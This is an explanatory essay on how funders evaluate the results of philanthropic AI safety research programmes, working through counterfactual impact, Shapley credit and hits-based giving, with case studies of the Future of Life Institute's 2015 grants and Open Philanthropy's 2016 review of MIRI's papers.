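# Evaluating the outcomes of philanthropic AI safety research programmes

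## What funders of AI safety research try to measure

AI safety research is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model can help someone design a biological weapon, or developing methods to keep an AI agent under human control. Other work concerns policy, computer security or training new researchers. AI companies and governments pay for some of this research, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest. Since 2015, philanthropists have built up staffs, panels and funds to decide where their money goes.

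Much of that giving runs through managed programmes. A managed programme is a set of grants or places that named staff or panels choose to serve one stated purpose, rather than a donor's unrelated single gifts. It may be a fellowship that trains a cohort of researchers each year, a fund that takes applications all year round, or a call for proposals, in which a funder publishes a list of research questions and invites people to apply. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, mentions one such call, worth $40 million, for technical research. Alexander Berger is the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

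Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grants platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, gives an idea of the scale:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 public | $1B | Mostly its staff's own research, some calls for proposals |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | no figure | $200M | Its advisers' research, occasional calls |
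| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | Applications, which part-time recommenders read |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | Calls for proposals, mainly to academics |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 projects | $8M | Public proposals, from which donors and regrantors pick |

Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview advises other wealthy donors. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019, and Moskovitz joined him in 2026. Manifund gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets to grant at their own discretion. Many of the sums are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another.

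Even the cost of AI safety funding depends on what is counted. The $409 million for Coefficient includes all the public grants of two funds, one of which also covers other global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gives a total of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million the year before. Technical safety research alone came to $157 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Dividing results by cost requires choosing among these figures, the largest of which is more than twice the smallest.

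Coefficient Giving is also committing money faster. It committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in the whole of 2025, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Because grants get less checking beforehand, evaluators have more to find out afterwards.

### From money to lower risk

Evaluators of aid programmes have a standard way to set out what a programme is supposed to do, which the World Bank's handbook *Impact evaluation in practice* calls a results chain. Inputs (money and staff) support activities, activities produce outputs, outputs lead to outcomes, and outcomes are meant to lead to a final goal. One of the handbook's examples is a Mexican scheme that gave poor households cement for their dirt floors. The output was a cement floor, which took about a day to lay. The hoped-for outcomes were fewer parasites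 and less diarrhoea among small children, and researchers could measure both by visiting the houses.

In AI safety, an output is whatever a grantee directly produces, such as a paper, a piece of software, a trained person, or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models). An outcome is a change that follows from an output, such as a laboratory running the benchmark before releasing a model, or the trained person taking a job in safety research. The World Bank handbook draws an important distinction between the two, because the people running a programme control its outputs directly, while outcomes depend on what others do with them, such as whether a company uses a benchmark that a funder paid for.

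The final goal is to lower the chance of disaster. Berger and Oehlsen are most concerned about extreme misuse (such as engineered pathogens or automated repression), loss of control over advanced AI agents, and change so rapid that it sets off a global security crisis. Their programme has more modest, intermediate aims. They want society to see what AI systems can do, have safeguards against the worst cases, and have enough capable people and institutions to respond.

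Nobody can observe whether AI safety research lowers risk, because the harm is rare, lies mostly in the future and may happen only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. The chance of no catastrophe is then 90.1 per cent with the programme and 90 per cent without it. Whether or not a catastrophe happens, the result should shift anyone's odds that the programme worked by no more than about 1 per cent. A conventional trial would need a sample of roughly 1.4 million worlds in each arm to detect the difference.

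The direction of the last link can also be in doubt. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post by their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who asked whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. A funder that counts a new law as a good outcome is assuming that the law reduces this risk.

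Funders measure the early steps between a grant and the outcome they want, and rely on argument for the later ones. Money moved is the easiest thing to count, but Coefficient Giving calls it only a proxy, saying its "ultimate goal isn't to move money". Papers and trained people come next. Later results are closer to what the funder wants but harder to attribute to the programme.

### What would have happened anyway

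Suppose an evaluator has found an outcome worth having, such as a researcher at work on safety. The programme's counterfactual impact is the difference it made to that outcome:

$$\text{impact} = E[\text{result with the programme}] - E[\text{result without the programme}]$$

The *E* stands for expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The World Bank handbook uses the same subtraction without the *E*, and explains that it is hard to carry out because nobody can observe both terms for the same person, who either took part or did not. Evaluators usually estimate the missing term from the results of a comparison group of similar people outside the programme.

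An invented fellowship shows how much can hang on this. It has 12 places and costs $600,000. Two years later ten of its fellows work in AI safety, and the annual report announces a success rate of 83 per cent. (Coefficient Giving cites a headline of this type for MATS, a fellowship it funds, which reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in the field.)

Now suppose that seven of the ten would have entered the field anyway, perhaps because they had other offers or had already published on the subject. The fellowship then changed three careers. Two of those three people hold posts for which the employer had an equally good candidate, who has since gone to work on something else. Much the same work would have been done in those posts without the fellowship, so the field has gained one researcher. The fellowship cost $60,000 per success as the annual report counts it, $200,000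 per changed career and $600,000 per additional researcher.

The subtraction also magnifies mistakes. Miscounting the ten by one changes that count by a tenth, but estimating the seven as six or eight changes the answer by a third, from three to four or two, and nobody can look up the seven. A count of careers also leaves out some gains. If each of the seven started work half a year sooner because of the fellowship, that adds three and a half years of research that the count omits. The two disappointed candidates might also have found other safety jobs, in which case the field did gain from those posts.

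The two posts are examples of replacement, in which someone else would have done the same work, so a visible result adds little. How much to subtract for replacement depends on what is scarce. For hiring at Coefficient itself, the deduction may be close to nothing. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that when a strong candidate turns down an offer there, the usual result is "just one fewer grantmaker", because hiring rounds routinely close with fewer people than planned. The deduction is large for a post with a long queue of equally good applicants.

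Funders also replace one another. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, warned in 2016 against funding things that suit another funder. Either the other funder would have paid soon afterwards, so the grant only speeds things up a little, or it had already declined for good reasons. People disagree about whether that worry still applies in AI safety. Muehlhauser writes that with one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year, which suggests that few other funders are ready to pay. A commenter under the post objected that he could name five organisations that could use another $10 million well right away. Muehlhauser replied that some such groups want money from other sources, that some are waiting in his team's queue, and that for others the extra spending would do good but fall below Coefficient's bar. If he is right, evaluators can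 infer little from a grantee's unfilled budget about what would have happened without a given grant, since other funding may already be coming.

### Average credit, marginal credit and shared credit

The fellowship's average return was one additional researcher for $600,000. A donor considering paying for three more places needs to know the marginal return, meaning what the extra money would buy. That depends on the applicants who ranked 13th to 15th. They may be weaker than the first 12, but they may also have fewer other ways into the field, in which case an extra place could achieve more than an existing one.

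A marginal grant is one that a funder would not have made with slightly less money. Coefficient Giving has long tried to equalise returns at this margin, so that another dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds. It describes many of its best grants as "deeply inframarginal", meaning that they were far above its bar for funding, often after staff had recruited a founder or helped to create the organisation. A review that averages these grants with the rest may be fair to the past programme but mislead the next donor about what more money would achieve.

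Both measures go wrong when a benefit appears only after enough people have contributed. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, use the example of two farmers and a rock that neither can lift alone. The first farmer to arrive adds nothing, and the second seems to lift the whole rock. Similarly, a research team that needs five engineers to build a test cannot build it with four. An evaluator who judged the team at that point would advise against hiring the fifth engineer, even though that hire would make the test possible.

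When a project has several funders, it can be hard to divide the credit among them. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and is worth 15 units of good. The project needs both donors, so each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 15, and the claims add up to 30. Counterfactual impact can also give too little credit when people's work overlaps. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

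The Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that deals with cooperation, avoids both results. Imagine the participants joining one at a time. Note how much each adds on arrival, then average over every order in which they could have arrived. For participant *i* among *n*, where *v(S)* is what a group *S* achieves by itself, the formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

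The shares always add up to the total. Sempere's donors get 7.5 each, and Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus. If an organisation creates a post worth 100 and three equally good applicants want it, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.33.

When one funder's grant depends on others giving, their counterfactual credits can add up to more than the total raised. Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round that opened in 2026, listed $10 million from Tallinn on condition that others put in $10 million, according to Manifund. If good done is proportional to dollars, the others would have given their share regardless, and Tallinn's money would otherwise have achieved nothing, then the round would have $10 million without him and nothing without the others. His counterfactual credit is therefore $10 million and theirs is $20 million, a total of $30 million for a $20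 million round. Under the Shapley value, the others get $15 million and Tallinn gets $5 million, which is less than he paid because his money depended on theirs.

Sempere recommends that people choose projects by Shapley value. He argues that individuals who maximise counterfactual impact can all crowd into one project where each is indispensable, and achieve less in total than they would have on separate projects. This is a real danger, but Shapley value can also reward redundant work. Someone who funded Leibniz would get half the credit for calculus, even though Newton would have invented it anyway. Shapley value is a fair way to share credit afterwards, but when deciding what to fund next, it is safer to compare what would happen with and without the grant, provided that funders talk to one another.

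To calculate the Shapley value, an evaluator needs a value for every possible combination of participants, including those that never existed. Côté and Steuwer accept the Shapley value in principle but conclude that donors to aid and development never have enough information to use it. The shares it assigns also depend on how the evaluator groups the participants, for instance whether a government counts as one body or ten. Sempere works through such a case.

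### When a few grants carry the total

The discussion so far has counted all fellows and grants about equally, but many funders of AI safety expect their results to be very unequal. Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy set out an approach he called hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects and expecting a few enormous successes to make up for the failures. He was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. He compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. He would regard them as equally promising, because the expected value of each is 500 deaths prevented.

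Karnofsky drew his evidence from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which by some accounts saved over a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He admitted in a footnote that such a list may suffer from survivorship bias, because nobody keeps a matching list of failed bets. His partial answer was that few philanthropists were that prominent, so the successes were not selected from a very large group.

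A success rate is close to useless for judging a programme of this kind. Ten of Karnofsky's safe grants would have a success rate of 100 per cent and ten of his risky ones an expected rate of 10 per cent, even though both sets would do the same expected good. A funder could raise its success rate just by picking easier projects.

The average gives a big success its full weight, but with few grants it is nearly as bad. Ten of the risky grants have a 35 per cent chance of producing no hits, which makes the measured average zero. They have a 39 per cent chance of producing exactly one, which gives the correct figure of 500 deaths prevented per grant. In the remaining 26 per cent of cases, the average is at least twice the true value. The problem is worse when hits are rarer. If each grant had a 1 per cent chance of preventing 50,000 deaths, a programme of a hundred grants would still have a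 37 per cent chance of producing no hits.

Hits-based giving makes weak programmes hard to identify. Ten failures in a row are certain if the grants were worthless and fairly likely if each had a 90 per cent chance of failure, the odds Karnofsky was willing to accept. Such a run multiplies the odds that the grants were worthless by slightly less than three, which is some evidence, but a determined funder can explain it away. People also overstate how much failure hits-based giving implies. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a proposal for outsiders to count the successes, takes it to mean that 90 per cent of grants have zero impact, but Karnofsky said only that he was willing to fund projects with such odds. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the explainer that has since replaced his essay, describes a milder expected pattern, in which some grants achieve nothing, many do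 about as well as staff predicted, and a few account for a disproportionate share of the good.

If a few grants account for most of the total impact, evaluators should spend most of their effort on those grants. Coefficient Giving's first grant to the programme that became MATS may be one of them. It gave $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project of some people connected with Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows. How much credit the grant deserves depends on whether someone else would have provided the money, and a mistake about that could outweigh careful work on dozens of smaller grants. Evaluators also have no count of deaths prevented to show that the grant was a major success, so they have to infer this from where the alumni went and from a view of how much their work matters.

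Funders can use forecasts to check their grantmaking without waiting for hits. Coefficient Giving says that its staff estimate the odds of success when they investigate a grant and track those estimates over time. If the estimates are accurate, about a fifth of the projects that staff gave a 20 per cent chance should succeed. But people can only score a forecast if it names an event they can check later, such as a finished benchmark or a new hire, so these forecasts also measure outputs and early outcomes.

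## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, reviewed after eighteen months

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, issued the first formal call for proposals in AI safety research. In January 2015 it held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute set aside about $6 million of this for a first round of grants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 and published a review of the results of its funding in April 2017, a year and a half after the projects began.

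The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page reprints the call for proposals, which offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and centre grants of up to $2 million for research on AI policy. Projects had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable, and reviewers were to rate proposals by "expected positive impact per dollar". The institute wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone, and warned that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US government research funder.

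Applicants first sent a summary of a few hundred words. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that March that about 300 had applied, requesting about $100 million in total, and that reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. Outside experts assessed the full proposals confidentially, and a panel met in late June to make the final choice. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, about half of those invited.

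The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every grant. Thirty-two went to research projects, from $20,000 for a study of how AI systems might learn human concepts to $342,727 for Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which worked on aligning machines' goals with human values. Four paid for conferences and education. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a centre on AI strategy.

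Open Philanthropy helped to select and shape the grants as well as fund them. Its staff read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals without money, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). One of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. Musk's money had to go out in equal parts over three years, so one-year and two-year projects would have left some of it unspent. Howie Lempel, the staff member in charge, worked on budgets and helped to reshape about ten projects to fit this schedule.

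### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) addressed four questions: whether Open Philanthropy had influenced the selection of projects as it had hoped, whether the call for proposals had done the good it expected, which projects existed because of its money, and what it had learned. Open Philanthropy had made the grant mainly to help the field grow, and it acknowledged that this made success hard to assess.

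Open Philanthropy's evidence on selection was mostly about Amodei. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and ten advanced. Staff believed, but were not certain, that these ten would have dropped out without him. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either lost or withdrew. Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that his presence had helped.

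The first round may have been rejecting good work. Proposals that the other reviewers would apparently have cut won funding 40 per cent of the time, not far below the rate of about half for all finalists. But there were only ten such proposals, and Amodei sat on the review panel, so the panel's approval was not fully independent evidence of their quality.

Open Philanthropy also thought it reasonable to credit the four projects largely to its own involvement. But the round had a limited budget, and without those four the panel would probably have funded others. Amodei's contribution was the difference in value between the four projects and the ones they displaced, which nobody estimated.

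To give a rough idea of how many researchers the programme had reached, the review repeated the institute's counts of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. Both counts are generous. The institute's own list gives no journal, conference or workshop for eight of the 43 papers. These eight include working papers, preprints and a technical report from 2013, two years before the grants. Peer review is not a measure of importance, however. One of the eight introduced logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, which the institute thought could "revolutionize" parts of economics and game theory. The grants themselves paid for 15 workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). The institute's list of workshop participation and presentations includes two blockchain workshops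 and a panel at Davos.

The reviewers learned more by sorting the projects. Daniel Dewey, by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, made the main judgements:

| Group | Grants | How valuable? | Likely without this call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help | No judgement given |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | Unlikely |
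| Policy and strategy | 6 | Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and groups in the effective altruism community | 8 | Perhaps a minor benefit from association with the other projects | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable; Open Philanthropy later funded both | No judgement given |

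Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The Center for Applied Rationality teaches reasoning skills.

Even if none of these groups overlap, they cover only 29 of the 37 grants, so at least eight got no verdict. Only the nine promising projects were both judged favourably and said to have probably needed this call. The sorting also gives every grant the same weight, although the Oxford centre alone received 22 per cent of the money. Dewey had "relatively low confidence" in his judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

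The review also looked for wider effects. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher, had used grant money for a workshop at a major machine learning conference, which seemed to have helped build the field. Russell had persuaded the NSF to include similar language in one of its own calls. Reviewers also wondered whether the grants were linked to a US defence programme on explainable AI, and thought that press coverage of AI risk had become more accurate. Such effects are hard to credit to the grants. In the NSF's case, an official had contacted Russell partly because of an open letter that the institute published in January 2015, before it made any grants. Open Philanthropy concluded that its money had probably added relatively little to these benefits, since the institute's call would have gone ahead without it.

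### Two ways to count the funder's share

A simple way to credit Open Philanthropy is to give it a share of the papers equal to its share of the money. That requires a total, and the institute has published several. The 2015 annual report gives $7.1 million, while the programme's web page gives $6.5 million. The 37 amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. (A headline figure of $11 million, in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, covers the whole programme, including about $4 million that the institute kept for later.) Using the sum of the individual grants, the average credit is:

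$$\frac{1{,}186{,}000}{6{,}704{,}830} \times 43 \approx 7.6 \text{ papers}$$

The other two totals give similar results, 7.2 and 7.8, so by this measure Open Philanthropy's money produced seven or eight papers.

Open Philanthropy's credit depends on what its money changed. When it decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects were below the bar for funding. This is consistent with the size of its contribution, since eight average-sized project grants would have cost $1,189,000, almost exactly what it gave. Reviewers read the eight projects' first-year reports and judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. By this estimate, Open Philanthropy spent about $198,000 per reasonably successful project.

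Outsiders cannot tell how many papers those eight projects produced, because the review does not name them. The institute's 2016 annual report names the grantee behind each of 41 papers, which came from only 18 of the 37 grantees. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, produced six. The other 19 grantees had none, though some of them were funded to run conferences or teach rather than to write papers. The eight marginal projects could therefore account for anything from no papers to 26. Eight typical projects would have produced about nine, but the panel had ranked these eight lowest. The average credit of 7.6 papers is therefore weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy's contribution added.

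It is also uncertain whether all eight projects depended on Open Philanthropy's money. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it "very unlikely" that the proposals it supported would otherwise have won a grant from the call, because Musk's contribution was capped. By 2017 it found it plausible that the panel would have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. In that case, part of the money went into larger budgets for projects that would have won grants either way. Open Philanthropy had also thought from the start that some winners would have found money elsewhere, but did not consider this a major concern, because it also wanted the call as a whole to succeed and talented applicants to stay interested in safety. If two of the six successful projects would have gone ahead regardless, the cost per additional success rises from $198,000 to nearly $300,000.

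AI Impacts, a project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, already existed when it won a $49,310 grant. Its founder, Katja Grace, wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that an Oxford institute had paid for work until September 2015 and that the new grant covered another year. Together, the two sources of funding were enough for a part-time researcher. The new grant bought a full year of additional research if no other donor would have paid for that year, but very little if one would have. The project's papers and web pages would look the same in both cases, so an evaluator would need to find out whether another donor would have paid.

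### Old work under a new label

The most useful lesson in the review was that Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety but in practice continued work the applicants would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy did not say how many of the 37 projects fit this description, or whether it had confirmed any case.

Relabelling other work as safety research inflates a count of papers, because the count includes papers that would have appeared without the grant and may contribute little to safety. Asking researchers whether a project would have happened without the call for proposals does not settle the matter. A researcher can truthfully answer that the safety project would not have existed, even if only its description would have been different.

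The institute's list of papers shows how hard relabelling is to detect from outside. The 2016 annual report adds a note on each paper's relevance. *Safely Interruptible Agents* is plainly connected to safety, since it describes how to stop a learning system from taking human interruptions into account in its decisions. The connection is less obvious for another paper, on a technique for counting the solutions to logical formulas, which comes with a note that the result could make probabilistic inference more robust. However, the grant behind it was openly for robust inference, and Open Philanthropy had cited the project in 2015 as an example of a promising direction, so a technical title is not evidence of relabelling.

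A better test would compare each project with what the researcher was doing before. The institute had much of the information needed, because applicants had to explain in their full proposals how the work fitted into their existing research and list all current and pending funding. Neither the institute nor Open Philanthropy published such a comparison.

Small budgets may have made the problem worse. Many of the projects ran for three years at an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that this guidance had led some strong applicants to withdraw and partly explained why few winners worked on deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's leading models. A grant too small to cover a hire for a new line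 of research is also easiest to spend on existing work.

### How much weight the review can bear

Open Philanthropy kept its 2015 promise to write publicly about the projects' progress. It published unflattering material, including the two projects that fell behind and Lempel's doubt that the grant had been worth the substantial time he spent on it, though he thought it had been worth the money. It also said where it was guessing. Readers can reconstruct most of its reasoning and disagree with it, for example about the four projects credited to Amodei.

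However, the people making the judgements were assessing their own work. Dewey had helped the institute run the call before he joined Open Philanthropy, and Lempel was judging the value of his own involvement. The review disclosed that Steinhardt, whose workshop it praised, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The institute's staff read the page before publication. Open Philanthropy also gave the institute another $100,000, mainly to run a further call for technical research. The Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records, dates that grant to May 2017, a month after the review. Nobody without a stake in the programme checked the verdict, though that doesn't mean it was wrong.

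The review also came early, when many projects had more than a year left. First-year reports are grantees' own accounts of their progress. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists later work such as Koh and Liang's paper on influence functions, a method for tracing a model's prediction back to the training examples that shaped it. An evaluator in early 2017 could not have known how other researchers would respond to that paper.

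Waiting would have solved that problem, but outsiders can't check the review's judgements later because Open Philanthropy left out most project names. It did so to avoid harming reputations, which is understandable when its confidence was so low. The most informative check would have been whether the four projects it thought best for the field turned out to be, since Open Philanthropy expects a few grants to produce most of the value.

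There appears to be no later assessment of the 2015 grants, by either funder or by anyone else. The institute reported that its grantees wrote 33 papers and took part in 118 conferences and workshops in 2017, but its list for that year repeats at least two papers from the year before. In *December, 2017 Newsletter*, Kumar (2018) called the first round successful without giving a measure of success. When the institute announced the 2015 winners, it said it would spend the remaining $4 million on "the areas that emerge as most promising" (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The second round gave $2 million to ten teams working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at all mental tasks (Future of Life Institute, 2019, *2018 Annual Report*). Two of the ten leaders, Stefano Ermon and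 Owain Evans, had also won grants in 2015. The institute explained that research on nearer-term safety was now better established, but it published no comparison of the different areas' results in the first round.

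## Expert readings and citation counts: the reviews of MIRI's research

A few months before it reviewed the 2015 grants, Open Philanthropy examined one organisation, MIRI, much more closely, asking a dozen experts to review its research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, produced six of the 43 papers from the 2015 grants. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, mainly on what it called agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how a highly reliable AI system would reason and make decisions. Its papers did not always fit an academic subfield, so few people had the background to judge them. In 2016 its annual budget was about $2 million, and Open Philanthropy was considering giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers.

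### Who read what

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, nobody knows the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of pi, but a good reasoner should give it about a one in ten chance of being a 7. The fifth was about software that can reason reliably about programs like itself, such as a program that checks its own updates before installing them.

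Open Philanthropy influenced which papers were reviewed. It asked for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute. This also excluded older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have worked on. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes emails from before the review in which Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, mentioned another candidate, a paper on a problem in game theory. He gave it at least a 40 per cent chance of a good verdict from outsiders, higher than for any paper the reviewers received.

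Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Two advisers and two outside reviewers read each written paper, except that the paper on self-checking software had only one outside reviewer because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. No outsider reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Dewey saw it presented. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the advisers and decision-makers then met for a day.

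The funder asked the outside academic reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to obtain, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning under limited computing power. It asked its advisers how much progress the papers made on MIRI's own agenda and how useful further work of this kind would be in addressing AI risk. The academics therefore didn't have to answer a question most of them knew little about, but the funder put the most important question for the grant only to people who already advised it.

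### How far the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) reproduces nine reviews of the three finished papers:

| Paper | Outside estimates of difficulty | Outside views of significance | Advisers' ratings as AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (self-checking software) | About 20 people in the world could start at once; they would need well under a year | An important milestone | "Fairly typical"; "Less promising than usual" |
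| *Inductive Coherence* (logical uncertainty) | None | Not particularly interesting; not extremely impressive | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (logical uncertainty) | A couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write it up correctly; a day or two for a graduate student | Vaguely relevant; sheds no significant light | "Less promising than usual" or "No special claim to relevance" |

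The reviewers disagreed most about the paper on unbounded delays, which is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One outside reviewer thought a junior professor would need weeks to replicate the result, and the other thought any competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. They also contradicted each other about the existing literature, so at least one of them was wrong about it. One listed nine earlier works on learning from delayed feedback and said that some already allowed for delays of any length, while the other knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays.

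Close reading did reveal things that counting papers could not. The reviewer who knew the literature found gaps in the proof of the main result. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications. The same reviewer asked why MIRI had not used a simpler standard algorithm, and Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to show that this algorithm fails.

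The two reviewers disagreed about the paper's difficulty, but this mattered less because both thought the paper minor. No adviser rated any of the three papers above "fairly typical" as safety research. The adviser who gave that rating thought the work about as promising as other proposals they had seen, including those to the Future of Life Institute.

### MIRI's case against the test

Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews came in. He gave the paper on unbounded delays an 8 per cent chance of a good verdict from outsiders, a 57 per cent chance of a "meh" and a 35 per cent chance of a bad one. He also foresaw the complaint that it ignored standard simplifications. His forecast was less accurate for the paper on self-checking software, which he gave a 10 per cent chance of a good verdict but which impressed the outside reviewer most.

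MIRI argued that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time to understand why the problems mattered. If so, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence against progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer would be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 95 per cent of the time if it had not. A lukewarm review would then multiply the odds against real progress by only about 1.2, while an enthusiastic one would multiply the odds in favour by four.

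Soares reprinted a further objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI. Yudkowsky expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores, which a reviewer would think anyone could have found. On this view, how hard a result was to derive is the wrong thing to measure. He has a point, since a result can be useful without being difficult. But a funder can use difficulty to judge whether someone else could have done the work. If a graduate student could produce the result in two days, paying a specialist institute for it adds little, unless nobody else would have thought of the problem.

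Soares also thought that reading the papers one at a time missed what was interesting about them. He said that neither of the two finished papers on logical uncertainty was particularly compelling alone. One gave a method for respecting logical relationships between statements, and the other gave a method for learning from statistical patterns. MIRI had been surprised to find that the simplest versions of the two methods did not fit together, and its attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Soares had counted the two papers as a single result, but Open Philanthropy sent them out for review as two.

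A weak research group could make most of these arguments too, and Open Philanthropy had partly allowed for them. Dewey had many conversations with MIRI's staff during his 100 hours, but the grant's decision-makers remained unconvinced. However, Christiano had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. That fits MIRI's claim that its work looks better to people with more context, although he may also have collaborated with MIRI on earlier papers.

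### From the verdict to the money

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Its summary of the advisers' discussion described the reviewed output as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Today's leading models are built on deep learning, so this warning about the work's relevance has held up better than the estimates of its difficulty.

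After the verdict ruled out the $1.5 million a year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It thought a case could be made for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the amount that would best signal its attitude rather than basing the figure on the readings. Its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results. It doubted its own assessment, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with an early account of the problem of giving AI systems the right values. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review.

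Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, but it increased the funding after one. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the previous grant and close to the option Open Philanthropy had rejected. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) points out that the funder viewed MIRI's technical output more favourably after the logical induction paper.

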